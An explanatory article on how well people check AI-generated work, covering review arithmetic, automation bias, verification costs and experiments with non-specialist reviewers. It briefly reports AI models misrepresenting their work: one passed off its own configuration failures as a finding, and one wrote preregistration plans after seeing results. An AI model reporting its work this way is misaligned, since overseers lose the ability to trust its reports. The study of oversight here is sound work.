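# Human checking of AI-generated work in the professions: errors, skills and the limits of review

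## What it means to have people check AI-generated work

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or analysis on request. Most of it runs on large language models (LLMs), which learn to write prose and program code from vast amounts of text. The best known are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Office staff use generative AI to draft reports, slides, minutes and spreadsheets. Doctors use it to write up consultations, lawyers use it to prepare research memos and court filings, and programmers use it to write code and tests. The usual safeguard in all these jobs is a reviewer, a person who checks the output before anyone uses it. The reviewer is often the same person who typed the request.

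AI output is awkward to review because its mistakes are hard to see on the surface. When a junior colleague has misunderstood a subject, the memo usually has a wandering argument and slightly wrong terms. An LLM writes a mistaken paragraph as smoothly as a sound one and adds an explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how LLMs handle questions of cause and effect, gives this fluent explanation as one reason people find the advice credible. Invented sources come with a plausible author, journal and year, so a reader has to look them up to find out that they do not exist. Code can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing.

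*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, gave current models some of the organisation's own tasks. One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could use, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do. A reviewer who compared the write-up with the results would have found that they agreed, because the runs really had failed. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have had to ask why they failed.

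### One forecast, five kinds of check

Human oversight means any arrangement in which a person can inspect, correct, reject or stop what an AI system produces. These arrangements vary widely, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

A marketing manager at a furniture company needs a sales forecast for next year. She has never studied statistics, so she is a non-specialist here, meaning someone doing a task that normally belongs to another occupation. She uploads three years of order records to an LLM, which produces a chart, a table and two pages of explanation predicting 12% growth. The forecast is wrong for two reasons. Last spring the warehouse began splitting large orders into two shipments, and the records give each shipment its own row with the full value of the order. The model's code adds up the rows, so much of the growth is double counting. The forecast also doesn't account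 for the company's biggest retail customer leaving in March, because the file doesn't mention it.

In the lightest arrangement, the manager checks the work she requested. She can compare the forecast with what she knows of the market, and she may remember the departing customer, though the forecast contains no reminder. She cannot read the code, so she can catch the double counting only if 12% seems odd to her. She may be less likely to question that figure because she would like it to be true.

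She might instead send the forecast to her director, who reads it in ten minutes between meetings. The director has not seen the forecast before and knows more about the business. But the director sees only the finished report, without the data or the request behind it, and may well assume that the manager has already checked the figures.

If the company requires approval from a specialist, its data analyst opens the order file, notices the repeated order numbers and refuses to sign. This check is the most likely to catch the double counting, but it also takes the most time and effort. The time and effort needed to establish that an output is right is its verification cost, and for a forecast it can be almost as much work as making one from scratch. The analyst may also never have heard about the departing customer, which people in sales would be more likely to know about.

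Now suppose the manager hands the whole job to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to edit files, run code and so on. Every month the agent reruns the forecast and orders stock to match. Someone in operations reviews its actions in the log as they happen and can halt it. But each order looks reasonable given the forecast behind it, and being able to halt the agent only helps if the reviewer can see a reason to do so before the order goes out.

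Finally, the finance department might sample forecasts after release and compare them with actual sales. Its staff would find this error, but only in the autumn, when the warehouse was already full of unsold chairs. Sampling helps prevent errors in later forecasts but comes too late to correct this one, so it suits work that a company produces in bulk and where a single mistake does little harm.

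All five arrangements count as "a human in the loop", so a company using any of them could truthfully claim human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a work on the law and economics of data, frames the question as what must be true of the human for the safeguard to be real, and treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. That seems right in the example, where who holds the order file, who has heard about the customer and who has an afternoon to spare matter more than how the software displays the forecast. Some professions have little choice about the arrangement, because law or professional rules settle who must check.

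### Terms for errors and for the people who miss them

Suppose the company produces 100 such forecasts and 10 of them contain a mistake that matters. The error rate is 10%. If reviewers correct six of the ten, their detection rate is 60%. If they also wrongly change or reject nine of the 90 sound forecasts, their false alarm rate is 10%. The detection and false alarm rates have to be judged together, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. The quality of the forecasts the company releases can be calculated from all three rates.

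Over-reliance is following AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. Older research on cockpits and control rooms calls these misuse and disuse. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, note that disuse often begins after a machine has raised too many false alarms. The older research also distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by following an automated aid's wrong advice, as when the manager puts 12% into the budget. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when nobody mentions the departing customer.

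Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found it in aviation and in monitoring tasks, where it produced errors of both kinds. The report also cites evidence of it with AI, including in medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

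The term "automation bias" does not fit every case in which a person lets an AI error through. A manager who suspects that 12% is too high but accepts it anyway shows automation bias. A manager who accepts 12% because she cannot read the code has over-relied on the model, but she had no contrary evidence to discount. The difference matters in practice because a warning label might help with the bias but will not teach anyone to read code.

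Errors of omission deserve particular attention because the reviewer has nothing in front of them to doubt. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) studies models that leave out safety-critical signals when their instructions direct them to something else. It describes two stages of failure: the model omits a signal, and the human reader then fails to recover it. It argues that an omission is more dangerous when the model has high test scores, because people trust the model more even though it is just as prone to omissions. The claim about human readers is inferred from older work on automation, but it is plausible.

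Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would build or maintain it. If the company's analyst stops making forecasts and only approves them, their ability to judge those forecasts may fade.

### How much of this work there is

In the United States, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024, according to a national survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. In their summary for the St. Louis Fed, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they call adoption widespread but shallow. At least one worker in five uses generative AI in more than 80% of occupations, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, Nordqvist (2026) reports from the same survey that generative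 AI accounted for 6.3% of all work hours in May.

The polling company Gallup gets a higher figure with a broader question. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI of any sort at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Daily use reaches 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. Other countries look broadly similar where comparable figures exist. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI for work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 65% to 80% of public servants who use generative AI do so daily or weekly, depending on the region, and mostly for internal office tasks.

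Most of this work is reading, writing and analysis. Among the tasks that Bick, Blandin and Deming measured, AI help is most common in reading documents for technical information (61% of the people who do this task), preparing research reports (61%) and analysing data for trends (58%). Kemp's Gallup article *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) found that writing and editing was the most common use among AI users, at 51%, followed by analytics at 18% and coding at 16%. The furniture company's forecast is therefore an ordinary example of AI use.

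Some people use AI to answer questions when they cannot easily judge the answer. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* (2026) describes a 70-year-old Home Depot employee in Florida who consults an AI assistant on his phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies he doesn't fully know. If anyone checks those answers, it is presumably him, while the customer waits.

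### What better models change

As of December 2026, the strongest models can carry out very large projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and built a working prototype operating system from an empty folder, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR is a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can handle, measured by the time humans need to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task AI can handle had been doubling every four months, but progress is much stronger where a computer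 can check the answer than where the work calls for judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

The same unevenness appears inside a company that builds the models. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, twice the share in March. The success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

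Ordinary office work falls somewhere in the middle. Hong and colleagues scored AI output against the standards that Epoch applies to its own staff, and the two best models of October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them. Any of those outputs would have been rejected or sent back if a human had submitted it. A month later, Hong (2026) tested the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and still found none that met the standard.

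Better models remove the need for review on some tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. This will continue for narrow tasks whose results anyone can judge at a glance. For other work, better models change the problem of checking without removing it, for at least three reasons.

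The errors that remain in AI-generated work are harder to find. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026) that the gaps in the newest model no longer consist of simple errors or hallucinations (confident statements of things that are false). He had Fable 5.2 find an open question in his own field, locate the data and write the paper, which took less than an hour of his time. He also asked for preregistration, a public commitment to the method before seeing the results. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. Rereading the paper's argument would not reveal this serious fault.

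The volume of work to check also matters. Mollick's paper is 182 pages long. A second AI model, acting as peer reviewer, twice found problems that needed fixing, but no human, including Mollick, has checked the whole paper.

Good results can also lead people to trust the next result more than they should. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions that a model must answer from real spreadsheets and reports, which is similar to preparing the sales forecast. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got the rest wrong at least once, so a manager who carefully checked one forecast and found it sound has learned less about next month's than she might think.

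### Where the evidence comes from

Six kinds of evidence bear on how well human checking works. Theorists work out what a check could achieve under stated assumptions, and the weakness of this approach is that they have to choose those assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers give people AI output, often with planted errors, and count how many errors they find. The participants usually have little at stake and far less time than a professional would have on the job. Many of the key experiments also used models from 2023 to 2025. Their findings about how people respond to a confident answer will probably last, but their figures for how often the models are wrong are already out of date.

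Records of real work, such as the change history of a company's code, show what reviewers did when no researcher was watching, but they include only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. Case reports, such as one about a court filing that cited invented precedents, describe in detail how a check failed, but they can't be used to estimate how often checks succeed.

Surveys reach many people but depend on what those people are willing and able to report. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. The researchers did not observe this checking, and they point out that little research has looked at how people check in ordinary settings. Employment data cover whole economies without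 relying on self-reports, but they make it hard to separate the effect of AI from other influences on hiring.

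## What a human check can catch in theory

The furniture company's reviewers corrected six of its ten faulty forecasts but wrongly changed or rejected nine sound ones. If they had introduced errors into all nine, the company would release 13 faulty forecasts, three more than with no check. Whether a check helps depends on the reviewers' mistakes as well as the model's.

### The arithmetic of review

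Write *p* for the error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. A share *p* of the outputs is faulty, and the reviewer misses 1 − *d* of those. The remaining 1 − *p* are sound, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of them. The faulty share after review is therefore

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer repairs more outputs than they spoil, that is, if *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*. Review therefore helps only when *p* is above the break-even point, *f*/(*d* + *f*).

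A more careful reviewer than the company's might catch 60% of errors and spoil only 2% of sound outputs. The break-even error rate for this reviewer is about 3.2%. The last column of the table shows a reviewer who also catches 60% of errors but spoils no sound outputs.

| Faulty before review | Faulty after review (*d* = 60%, *f* = 2%) | Faulty after review (*d* = 60%, *f* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 8% |
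| 10% | 5.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The same reviewer, working just as carefully, improves the output of a model that is wrong one time in ten and worsens the output of one that is wrong one time in a hundred. In every 1,000 outputs from the second model, the reviewer misses four of the ten errors and introduces errors into about 20 correct outputs. The released work then contains about 24 errors instead of ten, and most of them are the reviewer's.

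False alarm rates in practice can be much higher than 2%. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Overwriting every rating they disagreed with would have made the ratings less accurate overall unless the system was wrong more than 18.5% of the time.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every false alarm as a new error, which is often too harsh. A director who sends a sound forecast back with a question uses up an hour of the company's time but doesn't make the forecast wrong. Reviewers can also avoid most false alarms by changing only what they can prove wrong. A lawyer who looks up every cited case and strikes out the ones that don't exist has a false alarm rate close to zero, so the review removes errors and adds almost none. But this rule lowers the detection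 rate because reviewers can't act on a suspicion, so the manager who thought 12% looked high would have to leave it unchanged.

A missed error may also do more harm than a needless change. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer from the table repairs 0.6 outputs in every 100 and spoils about two. The review still does more good than harm if a missed error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wrong change, as it easily might be in a drug dose or a court filing.

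Reviewers can fail to fix an error even after it has been flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models detection and correction separately in a simulation of the US food-aid programme. AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so only 64% of detectable errors are fixed. Failed corrections still take up review time. When reviewers correct only 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reach their target by reviewing only what the AI flags, compared with 21 when they correct 100%.

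### When a check is worth its cost

Handing work to AI saves time only if the time to generate and check a draft is less than the time to do the work oneself multiplied by the share of drafts that pass the check, since someone has to redo the rest. If an analyst needs three hours to make a forecast, but ten minutes to request one from a model and an hour to check it, at least 39% of the drafts must pass for the model to save time.

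Once a draft exists, checking it is worthwhile only if the expected loss prevented is greater than the effort of checking. That expected loss is the error rate times the detection rate times the loss from one error. If a missed error takes ten hours to put right, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of 36 minutes per draft at an error rate of 10%, and 3.6 minutes at 1%. An hour-long check is not worthwhile at either rate unless errors cause larger losses than this.

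Reviewers can also decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to find an error. A sensible worker stops when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of later work. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if the check misses it. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 0.85%. The best check lasts about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and less than one minute at 1%.

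In both cases, 0.85% of the released drafts are faulty. The worker stops checking when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and that point depends on how serious errors are and how hard they are to find, not on how good the model is. A better model therefore shortens the check but leaves the released work no cleaner, until the model is so good that the worker is right not to check at all. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number released.

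This result assumes that the worker knows the error rate and never spoils a sound draft, and that there is always somewhere left to look for errors. The last assumption fails for a short document, because a reviewer can check everything. In Lijo's own test, an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and no error got through when it looked up all nine.

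Misjudging the error rate does more damage. In the same test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked every brief. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. A test on one AI model is weak evidence about people, but the model of checking predicts an effect in the same direction for anyone. In the ten-hour example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses about 33 minutes overall. A worker who is too suspicious by the same factor loses seven minutes. Justifying trust also takes many checks. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85% takes 352 consecutive drafts, all checked and found free of errors.

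Lijo's worker takes into account all the harm from a missed error, but in most offices much of that harm falls on other people. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. In its illustrative figures, success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who cannot spot AI errors at all, and for whom doing the task takes one point of effort, would save that point by handing it over but lose 1.4 points on average, so this worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7 points, so the worker hands the task over. The better AI therefore lowers the institution's success rate from 75% to 70%, even though nobody in the example is careless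 or misled.

Huang and colleagues also fit their model to the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the expert panel slightly less often, in 39.5% of cases compared with 44.7% without it. The researchers present this as a way to connect the model to data, and 38 cases from one person are too few to show more than that.

### What a second reviewer adds

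A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, so together they will catch 84%.

Two reviewers in the same company tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 60% of all errors, but 30% are invisible to both because neither has the order file or has heard about the departing customer. Each then catches six in seven of the visible errors, and together they catch nearly all of those, or about 69% of the total. The second reviewer adds about nine percentage points, compared with 24 if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

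False alarms also add up. If each reviewer spoils 2% of sound outputs and nobody repairs them, two reviewers spoil about 4%. At an error rate of 10%, one reviewer reduces the share of faulty outputs to 5.8%, and two independent reviewers reduce it only slightly further, to 5.2%. The two reviewers who share a blind spot leave 6.7%. Adding a second check of the same kind can therefore make the results worse, so there is good reason to give the second reviewer different information or a narrower job.

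The same reasoning applies when the second reviewer is an AI system. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors, and all of them together caught 93, so pooling helped a lot because the systems caught different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the test does not show whether pooled review would leave a paper better or worse.

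Models sometimes share a blind spot because of how a question is asked. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gave four models from three companies statistics that could not establish cause and effect. The models pointed this out at least 91.7% of the time when the question was academic, but at most 18.3% of the time when they were asked for practical business advice, with no significant difference between the models. A second model given the same business request would therefore probably approve the first one's advice. A short follow-up asking the models to reconsider the causal relationships restored their caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, so changing the question helps more with this kind of error than switching models.

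### Why rare errors slip through

Research on people who monitor machines suggests that the detection rate, assumed to be fixed so far, falls as errors become rarer.

Writing about process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. She also didn't think engineers should make the machine fail more often to keep its operators awake, because the operators would stop trusting it.

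Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. An operator who cannot follow the system's decisions can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she called an impossible task. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise.

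Distraction makes this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system. They found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts showed it as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. On this account, complacency comes more from limited attention than from laziness. The director who reads a forecast in ten minutes between meetings is in the kind of situation that produces it.

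People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are concentrating on the search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in images that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In later experiments, the same group found that much of it occurs because people who seldom find anything become more willing to say that nothing is there.

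That change has a benefit, because people who are slower to report a problem also raise fewer false alarms. When a model is very accurate, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high detection rate. Suppose that at an error rate of 1% the reviewer's detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. If false alarms stay at 2%, the faulty share after review is 2.6%. If they fall to 0.2%, the faulty share is 0.8%, slightly below the 1% before review.

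These findings apply to some kinds of review better than others. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns control-room operators watching a dial, so it fits an employee watching an AI agent's log better than it fits an editor, who has something to do while reading. The prevalence effect is closer to ordinary review, because the volunteers judged separate images one after another, much as a reviewer works through a pile of documents.

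Better models therefore need not make supervision cheaper. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a simulation-based argument about checking AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. It adds that higher volume can outweigh better accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications an agency must review while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

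### The burden of not knowing when to stop

Lijo's worker can tell when to stop checking because they know the error rate, how long an error usually takes to find and the loss from missing one. Real reviewers rarely know any of these. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called this difficulty the "verification burden" in a November 2026 article in The Conversation. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It's Erasing Any Productivity* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article about her piece, links the idea to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

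Feigh mainly argues that checking has no natural end. People who write a pitch deck can usually tell when it is good enough, but those who check one don't know whether it contains an error, where it would be or what it would look like, so they have to decide for themselves what to examine and when to stop. They are also responsible for work they did not produce. A software practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through AI output line by line for that reason and working harder with AI than without it.

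Checking takes more effort outside one's own field. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research done with AI, points out that even experienced researchers lose track of which statements came from evidence and which the AI suggested. Delaying the check makes this worse, because the sources and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct. Checking takes people less effort where a machine can do it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) makes this point about software, where automated tests take over much of the work, and contrasts software with healthcare.

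### Whether checking cancels the gains

The Futurism headline says AI errors erase any gain in productivity. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) claims more cautiously that time spent checking offsets some, and sometimes all, of the time saved. It argues that a person who verifies AI output needs the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. As evidence that no boom has arrived, it cites an adjusted measure by which US labour productivity grew only 0.2% in a year. That figure can't settle the matter, because a technology that accounts for a few per cent of working hours would barely affect it either way.

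Studies of individual tasks are more informative, and most find that some of the gain remains. In a survey by the software company Workday, reported in Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026), most people said that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, and that nearly 40% of the saved time went on rewriting, fact-checking and correcting. Someone who saves five hours would keep about three. These are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

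That experiment is also the best evidence for the pessimists. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks for which METR allowed them to use early-2025 AI tools. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so Lijo's reanalysis of the data found that AI may have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. In METR's follow-up later that year, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, but only nine returned, and METR warned that the follow-up's people and tasks were not a fair sample.

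OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, provides data for estimating when checking would cancel the time AI saves. By Lijo's account, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft from GPT-5, which took about four and a half minutes to produce. Generating and reviewing a draft therefore takes 28% of the expert's usual time. If the expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch, AI saves time only when more than 28% of drafts are good enough to use. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert used only those drafts, the work would go 1.12 times as fast. With a model whose drafts passed 80% of the time, it would go about 2.1 times as fast. Even a perfect, instant model could make it only 3.7 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

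AI drafts have improved since GPT-5 came out more than a year ago. The limit set by review time will last longer, though it isn't fixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court filings in debt cases with an AI assistant were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster than people without one.

So the strong claim holds for tasks where few drafts are usable, or where checking a draft takes about as long as writing it. For other tasks, checking uses up much of the time saved, though not all of it. These figures measure only time, however, and a reviewer can save time by checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and sends it off after six minutes.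 In a survey of time saved, the second analyst would appear more productive.

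## Experiments on people using AI for work outside their own field

A manager who asks an LLM for a sales forecast is doing a data analyst's job without an analyst's training. She has to both produce the forecast and judge it, and AI may help her much more with producing it than with judging it. Most experiments on people in her position measure what they can produce, and a few also measure whether they notice when the AI is wrong.

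### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in late March and early April 2024. They randomly assigned half of 986 volunteers to use ChatGPT with GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and trained them for 15 to 20 minutes in how to ask it about technical problems. The other half learned to use Google, the programming forum Stack Overflow and the teaching site Khan Academy. Each participant was assigned two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. Only 573 people started, and the results cover the 487 who handed in both tasks. For comparison, 44 of BCG's own data scientists did the tasks without AI.

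All eight authors had a tie to BCG or OpenAI. Six are or were BCG employees, one works for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. OpenAI staff also helped design the tasks. Both companies would benefit from evidence that AI lets people take on new kinds of work. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and several of their findings are unfavourable to ChatGPT.

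The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could guide a person through them but would get them wrong on its own. In the coding task, participants wrote Python code to clean and combine two files of customer and product records, then named the five customers with the highest average cost in a given period. The instructions explained how to treat missing, junk and duplicate entries. In the prediction task, participants used past results of international football matches to work out how predictable each match was and which was the most surprising, and they had to choose their own method. In the statistics task, they responded to an AI's analysis.

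The table gives the average distance from the data scientists' performance, in percentage points.

| Task | Gap without ChatGPT | Gap with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 or 18 |

The paper gives two figures for the last gain, 17 and 18. The prediction task had no single correct answer, so its score is the distance from the closest submission by a data scientist. The remaining gap in coding was small enough to be due to chance, but the gaps in statistics and prediction were not.

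The coding score gives credit for each correct step, so it makes the consultants look closer to the data scientists than a client might find them. Of the 167 people who handed in the coding task with ChatGPT, five got the final answer right in the time allowed, and nobody did without it. Wiles and colleagues had planned to count correct answers but switched to counting steps when they saw how few answers were correct. Steps are a reasonable measure of skill, but somebody who asks for the company's five most costly customers needs the right five names.

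ChatGPT helped least with the simple cleaning steps (20 points) and most with combining and filtering the files (74 points). It closed 44 points of a 64-point gap on missing and duplicate entries. Duplicates also inflated the furniture company's forecast, but BCG's consultants had instructions to look for them, while the manager had none.

### Checking an AI's statistics

The statistics task most closely resembled review. Participants worked through a series of flawed outputs like those a chatbot might produce. The first was a plan for a model to predict whether a couple would take out a mortgage, using financial and personal data about past buyers. Participants had to find the plan's flaws and explain how to prepare the data, split it so that the model would be tested on cases it had not seen, and evaluate the result. They also interpreted residual plots, which chart the differences between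 a model's predictions and the actual outcomes.

In another part, participants looked at points on a chart and decided how to classify new ones. The last scenario was a probability problem about a missing delivery truck, in which a manager has to choose a route. Some questions were multiple choice and others required written answers. Wiles and colleagues told participants not to paste the questions or images into ChatGPT or Google, so that they would have to think about what to ask.

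ChatGPT helped much more on some parts than on others. On finding errors, people without it scored 42 points below the benchmark, and ChatGPT closed 39 points of that gap. It closed 19 of 38 points on the chart questions and only about seven of 22 on probability. So non-specialists who could ask a model about a faulty analysis found far more of the errors in that analysis than those who had to rely on web searches.

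That is good news for people who check work outside their own field, but the setting made checking easier than usual. The researchers had planted errors and asked about them, so participants knew to look for them. Participants also spent about an hour on the task with or without ChatGPT, although it saved them nine minutes on coding and 14 on prediction. The paper doesn't separately report how often they criticised sound steps. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the same model, graded the written answers. It might have given higher marks to answers that ChatGPT had helped to write, although a data scientist validated its grading.

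### What the consultants took away

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses and how to filter rows in Python. The people who had used ChatGPT did no better. They were about five points ahead on one question and more than seven behind on another, but neither difference was clearly more than chance. The paper's title therefore compares ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they have it on.

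Each person had spent at most three hours on the tasks, and the comparison group had been learning from other sources. The test therefore shows that ChatGPT taught people no more than a web search did over a few hours, and it is weak evidence about the effects of months of use. Even so, a consultant who has just finished an analysis with ChatGPT is no better prepared to review the next one without it.

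Using ChatGPT also made people trust the model more. Wiles and colleagues asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven puzzles. GPT-4 couldn't do four of them: choosing the next move in a game of noughts and crosses, drawing the word "hello" with keyboard symbols, splitting a $10 bill by what each person had ordered, and picking out cities with even-numbered populations. The comparison group estimated its chances on these four at 65% to 75%. The people who had used ChatGPT gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher, although the two groups had been equally confident before the experiment.

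These puzzles are out of date as a test of AI, but people may well keep reacting to AI as the consultants did. ChatGPT had helped the consultants with things they could not do alone, and many of them could not tell how often the result was still wrong. The experiment doesn't show that such people check too little, because those who overrated GPT-4 at the start gained almost as much from using it as everyone else.

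### Marketers looking for flaws

Most people who receive an analysis from AI have no list of questions pointing to its weak points. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested what people notice without one. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals online, all with degrees and none with professional experience of programming or data science. Using AI for data analysis is already normal for this group. In Virk and Liu's two surveys, 18 of 26 people said they did so daily or weekly.

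Participants read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote the code and explained its methods and results in plain language, and participants saw only the explanations. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, so participants did not face the hidden coding mistakes they would face at work.

The researchers also took several steps to keep participants alert. A highlighted note with every task said that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Over-reliance is therefore a poor explanation for what participants missed.

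The participants reported 79 flaws but found none of them consistently. Nearly three-quarters involved technical content, so a lack of training did not stop them from criticising the technique. But many of the flaws were noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some that could lead to a bad decision. One analysis of how to raise sales covered only what the company had done before, leaving out options such as spending more on advertising than in its best week. All ten participants accepted this limit.

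Omissions were harder to notice than wrong steps. Most participants did not object when an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although any marketer knows about them. Some objections were mistaken. One participant wanted more data for testing the model than for building it, which is the wrong way round and would probably have made the analysis worse.

Some of these flaws could be noticed with little technical knowledge. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise above their average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI predicted sales only at $1,000 and gave the result as its answer. This doesn't show whether another price would be better. If the company would sell more at $850, for example, the answer understates the possible gain. A reader can see the problem by comparing the question with what the AI did. Five of the ten participants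 noticed it.

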